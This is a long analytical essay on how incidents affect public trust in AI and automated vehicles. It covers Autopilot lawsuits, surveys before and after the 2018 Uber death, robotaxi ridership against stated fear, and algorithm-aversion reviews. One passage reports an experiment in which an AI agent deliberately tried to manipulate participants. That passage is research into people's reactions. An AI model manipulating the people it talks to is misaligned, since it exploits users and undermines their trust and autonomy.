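Tesla has since settled at least two more lawsuits over deaths. One concerned a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The other concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck in California. His family's lawsuit accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of misrepresenting what Autopilot could do (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Tesla replied that Mendoza Martinez had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car.

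A trial would have been a useful comparison with *Benavides*, because here the driver himself had died. But Tesla settled, avoiding a jury trial over Musk's marketing claims, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla paid a large sum because it feared another angry jury or a small one because the driver seemed mostly to blame.

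Legal rules also keep some crashes away from juries. According to Marquette Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most American states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. Lawyers who expect that result have little reason to take the case to trial. Juries may therefore hear relatively few of the cases in which they would blame the driver most.

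For the carmaker, who was hurt can matter more than how jurors divide the blame. The finding of 67 to 33 cost Tesla $42.6 million in compensation because the victims were bystanders. Tesla would have owed no compensation if McGee had been the only person injured and had sued in one of those states. Awad and Levine hoped their work would help manufacturers estimate liability, but the victim in their double-failure stories is always a pedestrian.

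## Trust in driverless cars before and after the 2018 Uber death

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018, researchers were already surveying Americans about driverless cars. People who answered soon after the crash trusted the cars less than those who answered before it. About a month later, trust had returned to its earlier level, but people still considered the cars less safe than they had before the crash. Vignette studies can show that trust falls after an incident, but most end within minutes, so they cannot show how long the fall lasts.

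### Trust measured minutes after a story

Kox and Beretta (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents*, had 139 people read five vignettes about incidents involving generative AI. Participants reported significantly lower trust in AI chatbots and a significantly worse attitude towards AI after reading than before. "Significantly" means that chance alone would rarely produce such falls, but they could still be small. With 139 people, an average drop of about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the changes varied from person to person) would be enough. A related thesis with 185 participants, *The impact of AI literacy on the emotional reaction to AI mistakes* (Beretta, 2024), also found a significant fall in both.

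Participants who knew more about AI used chatbots more often and trusted them more, but their knowledge of AI did not predict how much trust they lost.

All 139 participants read about incidents, so there is no comparison group that read something harmless. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading five accounts of harm, so they could guess what the researchers expected, and that may explain some of the fall.

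Reading about a failure can surprise people, though. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how chatbots' invented answers had affected their trust, and 31 percent described a significant loss while 49 percent reported no change. According to the paper, a few respondents probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

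Newer experiments use real encounters instead of hypothetical scenarios. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that tried to manipulate them, and the researchers told them about the manipulation afterwards. Trust in AI in general fell from the start to the end of the study, even among participants who got no warning during the conversation. This is better evidence of how people react to an AI system's misconduct than a vignette provides, but it covers only a single session.

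### A survey that was already running

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that happened to be running when Herzberg was killed. The survey, on how Americans, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, saw driverless cars, opened about two weeks before her death and collected answers from 1,409 adults by the time it closed on 30 April. After the crash, all four measures dropped significantly: general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed, six weeks after the crash.

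Political scientists call this an "unexpected event during survey" design. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain that people who answer before the event serve as the control group and people who answer after it as the treatment group. Nobody assigns people to these groups at random, but if the day on which someone answers is unrelated to their opinions, the split is almost as good as random assignment. Researchers then subtract the average answer before the event from the average after it.

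Comparing trust before and after the crash has a major advantage over a vignette study because the crash really happened. Respondents heard about it from news reports and other people, and some never heard about it.

The main danger in comparing trust before and after the crash is that different kinds of people may have answered at each time. In Tapiro and colleagues' survey, younger, more educated and male respondents were more positive about driverless cars. Suppose men rate their trust at 60 out of 100 and women at 50, and the crash changes nobody's mind. If men make up 60 percent of the early respondents but only 40 percent of the later ones, average trust still falls from 56 to 54. Tapiro and colleagues included age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport in their analysis, which should reduce this problem, but it would not remove differences in other traits,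 such as how closely people follow the news.

Survey answers can also be affected by reactions to the event and by unrelated events that happen at the same time, which Muñoz and colleagues treat as separate problems. Uber reacted to the death by halting its tests in four cities, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there, so the survey measured the effect of the death together with these responses. An unrelated crash followed five days after the death, when a Tesla using Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in California and its driver was killed. The survey cannot fully separate the effects of the two crashes.

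Opinion may also have been drifting before the crash. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, ran more than 42 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries. The usual methods produced false positives at more than twice the 5 percent rate that researchers normally accept, mainly because the mix of respondents changed and opinions drifted over time.

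These problems make the recovery less certain than the initial drop. Researchers can measure the drop by comparing people who answered a few days apart, but to measure the recovery they have to compare early March respondents with late April ones, and both the mix of respondents and the news may have changed by then.

The sample was also too small to show that trust fully returned to its earlier level. If answers arrived evenly, about 350 people responded in the two weeks before the crash and about as many in the last two weeks of April. A comparison of two groups that size would miss a remaining drop of a tenth of a standard deviation about three times in four. Most of the lost trust had probably returned by then, but a small drop could have gone undetected.

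Surveying the same people before and after the event would remove the problem of changing respondents. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining the unexpected-event method with panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. A panel survey that already covered AI when an incident occurred could also show whether the same people who lost trust later regained it.

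### Polls and tweets from the same weeks

Other evidence supports the finding that opinion worsened after the crash, though none of it comes from a survey that was running when it happened. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares two polls of about 2,200 adults each. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36 percent in January to 50 percent by the end of March.

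Only 60 percent of the adults in the second poll had heard anything about the Uber crash. The share of all adults who thought the cars less safe rose by 14 points. If all of that change came from people who had heard about the crash, and they had started with the same opinions as everyone else, the rise among them was about 23 points. This estimate is rough because some people had heard only about the Tesla crash. Because every participant in a vignette study reads about the incident, such a study could overstate the effect on the public even if it measured readers' reactions perfectly.

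Telling people about crashes does not always lower their trust. In a 2021 poll quoted in Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*, respondents learned about several Tesla crashes and an official investigation. The share who trusted autonomous vehicles rose by one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Perhaps many respondents already knew about the crashes, or a brief description made less impression than Kox and Beretta's five vignettes.

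The American motoring organisation AAA asked drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that the share who said yes rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Among Millennials, who had been the most open to the technology, it rose from 49 to 64 percent.

Chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise in samples of about 1,000 people, but four months passed between the two surveys, and answers can change considerably without such a crash. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, notes that 78 percent had been too afraid to ride in early 2017. That share had fallen by 15 points by December, less than a year later. The crash raised it by more than ten points if it would otherwise have kept falling, but by less if the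 December figure was unusually low.

The change looked much larger on Twitter. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the Uber and Tesla crashes (*Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, 2021). The negative share rose from 14 to 46 percent among tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology, and from 19 to 30 percent among tweets about Uber.

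These percentages count tweets rather than people, so someone who tweets twenty times is counted twenty times. Software may also class a plain report of a death as negative, whatever its author thinks of driverless cars. The topics people tweet about change too. *The autonomous vehicle social network* found that after another Tesla crash, the most frequent words shifted from "amazon" and "startup" to "autopilot" and "vehicle". Penmetsa and colleagues' result is good evidence that the crashes changed what people talked about, but it doesn't reliably show how many people changed their minds.

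Public reaction to the first widely reported death involving Autopilot, in May 2016, was much weaker. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a survey that the consultancy AlixPartners ran two weeks after the news broke. Interest in self-driving cars had dropped by about three points, while awareness of them had risen by about ten. With some 1,500 respondents, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Another consultancy, BCG, found no significant change in opinion over the year to July 2016.

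| What people said or wrote | Before | After | Time between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too afraid to ride (2018) | 63% | 73% | About four months |
| Less safe than human drivers (2018) | 36% | 50% | About 11 weeks |
| Negative tweets about the technology (2018) | 14% | 46% | Adjacent 15-day periods |
| Interested in self-driving cars (2016) | Not comparable | About 3 points lower | About six weeks |

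The 2016 victim was driving his own car, while Herzberg was a pedestrian who had never agreed to take part in Uber's test. That may be why her death had more effect, but the surveys asked different questions, and two crashes are too few to tell. A vignette study could test this explanation by varying only the victim. It would be less useful for predicting how much news coverage each death would get.

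### How long the fear lasted

AAA's next annual survey seems to contradict Tapiro and colleagues' finding of a recovery. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reports that 71 percent of Americans were still afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle in early 2019, a year after the crash. AAA concluded that attitudes had not rebounded, according to The Drive's *Three in Four Americans Are Afraid to Ride in a Self-Driving Car* (2019).

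The two results are easier to reconcile given the questions asked. Fear of riding in a driverless car is closer to perceived safety than to trust or general impression, and perceived safety was the one measure that had not recovered in Tapiro and colleagues' survey. People may have regained their good opinion of the technology while remaining nervous about riding in the cars. If so, a company that tracked only general trust would have concluded too early that the crash no longer mattered.

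The 2019 figure may also have had little to do with Herzberg's death. Other crashes had made the news since then, and AAA itself attributed the figure to several crashes. The 63 percent from December 2017 is also unusually low among AAA's four figures, which run 78, 63, 73 and 71.

The length of a reaction can matter more than its initial size. Suppose a driverless taxi company that sells 100,000 rides a week loses a fifth of them after a crash. It loses 80,000 rides if the customers who left come back after four weeks, and just over a million if they stay away for a year. A vignette study in which a fifth of readers say they would stop riding is consistent with both outcomes.

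Researchers could question a vignette's readers again a month later, but they would mainly learn how fast the story's effect fades. After a real crash, people may keep getting news, such as an investigator's findings, criminal charges or a second crash, or they may hear nothing more and start worrying about other things. A vignette study would have to simulate those weeks with or without news to predict when trust would return.

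Recent work on chatbots suggests that even repeated trust ratings can miss a lasting change. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested messages that alert people to risks while they use a chatbot. Average trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points between the first and second week, but 19 of the 32 people whose rating stayed the same said they had become more cautious or critical. Similarly, some of Tapiro and colleagues' later respondents could have reported as much trust as the earlier ones but been warier of a driverless car at a crossing.

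Researchers are still asking for studies that follow attitudes toward driverless cars over time. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, calls such studies especially important because attitudes may change as people encounter more of the cars.

### A real crash, but still imagined rides

Tapiro and colleagues' survey involved a real incident, unlike vignette studies, but it did not record real decisions. Hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car in 2018, so when AAA asked drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in one, almost all of them had to imagine the ride, much as participants in a vignette study do.

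People's answers depended on what they were asked to imagine. In May 2017, Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults would not want to ride in a driverless car, while AAA's two surveys that year found that 78 and 63 percent of drivers were too afraid to ride in one. In AAA's 2019 survey, 71 percent were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, but 53 percent were comfortable with slow ones that travel short distances, such as airport people movers.

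The 2018 evidence therefore supports the limited prediction that trust can fall both when people read about a hypothetical AI failure and when they hear news of a real one. It cannot show how many people would have refused a ride, because Uber and Arizona's governor took the test cars off the road before the public could choose.

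## Stated fear of robotaxis and the number of people who ride in them

In 2018, Americans could only imagine riding in a driverless car. Robotaxis, driverless cars that people hail with an app, now carry paying passengers in a growing number of cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In February 2026, 71 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

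Waymo's ride totals are compatible with the surveys, though supporters of the technology often say that the rides prove the surveys wrong. If each rider took one trip a month, fewer than 1 percent of American adults could account for all of the rides. To find out whether frightened people would refuse a ride, researchers would have to study people who had a robotaxi available and a reason to go somewhere.

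### Ridership grew, but fear did not clearly fall

AAA's surveys found more fear of self-driving vehicles in 2025 than in 2022. Fronteras Desk's *Survey* (2024) reports that the share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, and was 66 percent in 2024. InsideEVs reports that 61 percent of 888 respondents were afraid in 2025 and another 26 percent were unsure. The five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

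Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that 53 percent of drivers in the 2025 survey would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. At least 8 percent were therefore afraid but did not rule out riding in one.

In Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, 43 percent said they would be "not at all" comfortable and 28 percent "not too" comfortable, according to *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). Another 16 percent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent extremely or very comfortable. Only 5 percent had ever ridden in a driverless car. The 28 percent figure is hard to interpret as a forecast of whether people will ride, because many people who are not too comfortable on a plane still fly.

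Other national surveys have found little sign that the public is getting used to self-driving cars. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index of comfort and purchase intent that was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61 percent of adults were not enthusiastic about the technology's development. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* found that drivers had become less comfortable with fully automated taxis, but it asked about cars that can drive themselves anywhere at any time, while today's robotaxis serve limited areas.

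Opinion of a robotaxi company and interest in using it can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. A forecaster who looked only at impressions would have expected demand to fall.

### How few riders half a million rides require

The weekly totals are counts of rides, so the number of people who take half a million rides a week depends on how often each person rides. The table assumes one paying rider per trip and about 270 million American adults.

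| How often each person rides | People needed | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 250,000 | 0.1% |
| Once a week | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Once a month | 2.2 million | 0.8% |
| Twice a year | 13 million | 4.8% |

By Pew's figures, about 19 million people would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, more than even the 13 million in the last row. If those 19 million each rode once a month, they would take about 4.4 million rides a week, nearly nine times Waymo's total. Waymo could therefore have as many rides as it does now without a single rider who would tell Pew they were uncomfortable.

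Waymo has some heavy users. In June 2026 it launched a subscription for its most frequent riders, with priority matching and 10 percent credits (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). But Pew's 5 percent may include people who have never been in a robotaxi. That share implies that more than 13 million adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, when Waymo was smaller than it is now. Some respondents may have counted a car with driver assistance, such as a Tesla on Autopilot.

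A robotaxi service can be highly visible even when few residents use it. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 5 percent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May had used a robotaxi in the past year. That would be about 385,000 of the county's roughly 7.7 million adults. If each of them rode once every four weeks, they would take almost 100,000 rides a week. People aged 18 to 39 and people with degrees were more likely than others to have ridden in one.

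The low share of riders is equally poor evidence that Angelenos are too afraid to ride. Only 28 percent had used Uber or Lyft, so most of the people who had not taken a robotaxi had not used those services either. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that 91 percent travelled in private vehicles and that Waymo did not yet serve most of the county or any major airport. Nationally, many people who would happily ride have no robotaxi to hail. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in only 14 cities by September 2026.

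Answers about safety were a poor predictor of use, even for familiar services. Among the Los Angeles respondents, 12 percent considered Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, but 28 percent had used them. For robotaxis, 9 percent considered them safe from accidents and 5 percent had used them. People who do not call a service safe may still consider it safe enough to use, or may have no better way to travel.

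Whether people ride in robotaxis also depends on the alternatives. In the same survey, 21 percent of women considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two about equally. A woman who worries about crashes might still choose a robotaxi because she worries more about being alone with a strange driver. A survey that measures only her comfort with driverless cars leaves out that comparison.

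Ride totals also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that the company gave about 315,000 rides a week in California in June, 288,000 in July and August, and a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard links the dip to the freeway pause, which made the service less useful for longer trips. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake the dip and recovery for a change in public confidence.

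It is also unclear whether the number of cars or the number of willing customers limits ridership. Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing for new areas or still recovering from the pause. If demand was the limit, price or waiting time could have been the reason as easily as fear.

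### San Francisco before and after the Cruise accident

San Franciscans have lived among robotaxis for longer than most Americans, and support for the services has risen in local polls. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who supported allowing driverless passenger services rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent. GrowSF, a political group in the city, commissioned the 2025 poll of 802 voters from the research firm FM3. The report gives no sample size or method for the 2023 figures.

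Soon after the first poll, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

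Support was therefore 23 points higher 21 months after the accident than just before it. But two polls that far apart would not have detected a temporary drop. Support could have fallen to 30 percent that winter and then recovered, as trust did within about a month of the 2018 Uber crash.

The suspension also changed which companies' cars people were judging. In September 2023, a San Franciscan asked about driverless cars might have thought of Cruise or Waymo. By July 2025, Cruise's cars had been gone for well over a year, and Waymo was the obvious example. Some of the rise in support may have come from people who distrusted Cruise in particular.

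GrowSF attributes the rise to familiarity and the cars' performance. That is plausible, and 30 percent of supporters said they favoured the cars because they were safer than human drivers. But supporters may have formed their opinion for other reasons and then cited safety to explain it. Also, without a similar city that had no robotaxis to compare, nobody can tell how much opinion would have changed anyway.

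The October 2023 accident did not visibly increase fear across the country. In AAA's survey, which runs early each year, the share who were afraid went from 68 percent in 2023, before the accident, to 66 percent in 2024. It had risen by ten points after the Uber death in 2018. The Cruise victim survived, and a human driver had hit her first, which may have made the robotaxi's part in the accident seem less alarming. Fear was also already high in early 2023, after a 13-point rise that the accident could not have caused.

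A later poll, by the San Francisco Chronicle in 2026, asked 1,077 registered voters about self-driving cars. In an article republished by Mass Transit, the newspaper reports that 42 percent called them a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. This doesn't show that support had dropped from the 67 percent in GrowSF's poll, because GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars and offered no option for mixed feelings. Adding a middle option can change the apparent result, as it did with the Moral Machine. If three in five of the Chronicle's mixed group had chosen support when they had to pick a side, the total would have been 65 percent.

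GrowSF's 2025 poll also came before several embarrassing failures by Waymo. During power outages that December, hundreds of its cars stopped in San Francisco intersections because they could not navigate them without working traffic lights. In 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. The Chronicle poll shows that many more voters still liked the cars than disliked them after the outages, but it does not show whether the outages changed anyone's mind.

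In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars entered construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Rides may well fall again as a result. As in the summer, it will be hard to separate customers who stop riding because they no longer trust the cars from those who stop because trips without freeways are slower.

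### Does riding make people comfortable, or do comfortable people ride?

People who have been in a driverless car are far more comfortable with them than people who have not. Pew found this in its February survey, and Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports the same from a University of Texas survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. JD Power found a similar gap two years earlier, according to InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*.

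| Survey | What respondents said | People who had ridden | People who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| University of Texas, 2026 | Comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident riding in a fully automated car | 76% | 20% |

People who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to choose to ride in them, so lower fear among riders doesn't show that riding reduces fear. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 percent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1 percent of people aged 65 or over. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education. Younger and more educated respondents were also more comfortable with the cars.

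For this self-selection to explain the whole gap, people who are extremely or very comfortable must have been about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else. By Pew's figures, about 50 of every 1,000 adults have ridden, and 20 of them are that comfortable. About 930 have not ridden, and 47 of them are that comfortable. So 20 of the 67 very comfortable people have ridden, or 30 percent, compared with 30 of the other 913, or 3 percent.

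A ratio of nine is large but plausible, given that the gap between age groups is even larger. Self-selection could therefore explain most of the difference, though probably not all of it. The same calculation shows that comfort and riding are only loosely connected for individuals, since most of the very comfortable people had never ridden and most riders were less than very comfortable.

JD Power also found that 34 percent of non-riders who had seen robotaxis operating in their city were confident about riding in one, compared with 20 percent of non-riders overall. Watching the cars in traffic may reassure people, but residents of the cities where companies launched robotaxis, such as San Francisco and Phoenix, may also have been more open to new technology from the start.

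Surveying the same people before and after a ride is a better test because it records each person's starting opinion. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 people drove an automated car in real traffic for the first time. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, a large change relative to the differences between participants. But they sat in the driver's seat, so they may have felt more in control than a robotaxi passenger would.

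*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) followed 161 people who rode in a driverless shuttle. People with high incomes or long commutes were more cautious beforehand, but their attitudes improved significantly after a successful ride. Abrupt braking made attitudes worse. The effect of riding thus depends on how the ride goes, which a comparison of riders with non-riders cannot show. In a JD Power (2023) study, fewer than half of robotaxi passengers (47 percent) said they had gained trust during a ride.

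None of these studies assigned rides at random. The people in the before-and-after studies had agreed to take part, so they were probably less frightened than the 43 percent of Americans who say they would be not at all comfortable riding in a robotaxi. Those studies also had no comparison group, and some participants may have reported more trust because they had just enjoyed a free demonstration.

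A field experiment could separate the effect of riding from self-selection. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who live in a robotaxi's service area but have never used one, and give free-ride vouchers to a random half. Suppose 40 percent of the voucher group ride, compared with 5 percent of the others, and three months later 30 percent of the voucher group are comfortable with robotaxis, compared with 23 percent of the others. The vouchers would have caused an extra 35 percent of the group to ride and raised comfort by 7 percentage points. If the vouchers affected comfort only by getting people to ride, then riding made 20 percent of those extra riders comfortable (7 / 0.35 = 20).

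The same experiment could test the surveys. The researchers would ask everyone beforehand whether they would accept a free robotaxi ride, then record who in the voucher group took one. If half of those who had said "never" used the voucher, their stated fear would have predicted their behaviour poorly. If almost none did, supporters of the technology should take the surveys more seriously than they usually do.

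Even if riding makes people more comfortable, it may not change what rules they want. Batur and Pendyala found that three quarters of Americans want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and three quarters want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in one were about as likely to want these things as people who had not.

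### Ten imaginary trips in Wuhan

Researchers can also make surveys more realistic by asking people who live where robotaxis are an everyday option. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) describes surveys from October 2024 and March 2025 that produced 336 usable responses. They were conducted in Wuhan, China, where Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a large driverless service called Apollo. The abstract calls all respondents actual users, but only 60.1 percent had ridden in one of the robotaxis.

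Each respondent read about ten trips across Wuhan, of 4 to 18 kilometres, and ranked four ways of making them. Cai and Wang took the prices and times from the companies' apps and an online map. One trip of 4.7 kilometres in the evening rush hour offered these choices:

| | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 19 minutes | 10.42 yuan |
| Taxi or ride-hailing with a driver | 18 minutes | 12 yuan |
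| Public transport | 34 minutes | 2 yuan |
| Private car | 11 minutes | 19.74 yuan |

About half of the respondents ranked the robotaxi first in at least five of the ten trips. Cai and Wang call the number of trips in which a person ranked it first "adoption behavior". But nobody took any of the trips or paid a fare, so the rankings are stated preferences. Someone could rank the robotaxi first because it seemed modern, yet take the bus because it cost a fifth as much.

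Using realistic prices and times is still an improvement on asking whether people would be comfortable in a robotaxi, because respondents had to weigh it against alternatives they knew. Many also had experience of the service. But the Swiss and German studies showed that realistic materials do not guarantee that a survey will predict behaviour. Cai and Wang did not compare the answers with respondents' actual journeys, so it is not known whether the realism helped.

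The choice of respondents probably made the robotaxis look more popular than they were. The researchers collected the first round of answers at more than 40 Apollo pick-up and drop-off points, where they were likely to meet customers. More than 80 percent of the final sample were between 20 and 39 years old. Ride-hailing drivers, who saw the robotaxis as competitors, were much less willing to take part. About 66 percent of respondents agreed that driverless taxis are safe, but this figure is not directly comparable to the 9 percent in Los Angeles, where a panel of county residents answered a different question.

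Cai and Wang conclude that cost sensitivity and the intention to use robotaxis influenced people's choices most, but their statistics do not support this. The estimates had t-values (the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty) of 0.44 and 0.42, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. The label "cost sensitivity" is also misleading, because people scored high on it mainly by agreeing that they would keep using robotaxis if fares rose to match or slightly exceed those of ordinary taxis.

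With a small change, the researchers could have turned some of the answers into revealed preferences. They could have told respondents that one of the ten trips would be chosen at random and their first choice for it booked, with the fare paid for out of their payment for taking part. Respondents would then have had a reason to rank their options by how they really wanted to travel. With respondents' permission, the researchers could also have checked Baidu's booking records to see who kept using the service.

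Even real bookings would have measured demand only at the fares people were charged. Cai and Wang write that heavy subsidies had cut Apollo's fares to about a third of those of traditional taxis, although the gap was much smaller on the trip in the table. Only 36.4 percent of respondents said they would keep using robotaxis frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis. Full robotaxis in Wuhan may therefore reflect acceptance of driverless cars or just the low fares.

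## Saying one prefers humans while using AI advice, stories and chatbots

People who say they would rather get advice from a human often follow an algorithm's advice just as readily. In one experiment, readers rated a story lower when they believed AI had written it, but gave up just as much money and time to find out how it ended. But dislike of AI sometimes affects what people do. When a company told customers at the start of a sales call that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

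### Where the idea of algorithm aversion comes from

The experiments that made algorithm aversion famous measured behaviour rather than opinions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people keep relying on human forecasters when statistical formulas usually do better. They cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average.

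In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They received real data about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each one had done compared with other students. A statistical model also made predictions for these applicants. Some participants first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were for 15 practice applicants, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both, and some skipped the practice. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Each forecast that was close enough to the truth earned $1.

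Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own forecasts. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, so rejecting it cost people money on average. Pride in their own judgment cannot fully explain the choice, because seeing the model's results had the same effect when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

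Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who chooses a slow route will probably dismiss the mistake, but may stop trusting a GPS that does the same. Participants in the virtual mazes reacted similarly to a faulty robot, although the volunteers in the smoke-filled building did not.

The name "algorithm aversion" is broader than this finding. People avoided the algorithm after seeing it make errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues thought that people who had not seen it perform might be willing to use it. Other researchers have since used the term for a general reluctance to accept decisions from machines, and some have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation.

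### Two reviews that disagree about behaviour

To reconcile these results, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy and job interviews.

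When both conditions held, people's responses to AI were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable than their responses to humans. Otherwise, they were 0.50 standard deviations less favourable. With a gap of 0.50, one person's response to a human would be more favourable than another person's response to an AI about 64 times in 100, so many people would still respond better to the AI.

The researchers also classified each outcome as an attitude or a behaviour. People showed stronger appreciation of AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they complained about AI but happily used it.

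In another review, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) conclude instead that aversion to AI shrinks as studies become more realistic. They combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The figures on their data page, *Descriptive Statistics*, only weakly support the conclusion about realism.

| Feature of the study | Share of results with it | Average response to AI with it | Average response to AI without it |
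|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | 15% | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Gave participants a real stake in their answers | 12% | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Took place in the field | 5% | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Showed participants more than text | 10% | −0.26 | −0.20 |

Aversion was weaker in studies that measured behaviour or gave people a real stake, but slightly stronger in field studies and studies that used more than text. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Zehnle and colleagues may have reached their conclusion by combining several features, but no single feature in the table establishes it.

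The two reviews need not contradict each other, because each compares attitudes in one set of studies with behaviour in another. Suppose most studies of attitudes were about medical diagnosis and most studies of behaviour about stock forecasts. The results would differ even if everyone acted as they said they would. The choice of studies may also matter, since the reviews also differ on robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots.

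Both reviews are also dated. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists no article published after 2022, and the other review stops at 2023, so few of the participants could have used ChatGPT before taking part. Aversion was already declining in Zehnle and colleagues' data, where it averaged 0.42 standard deviations in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those published since 2020.

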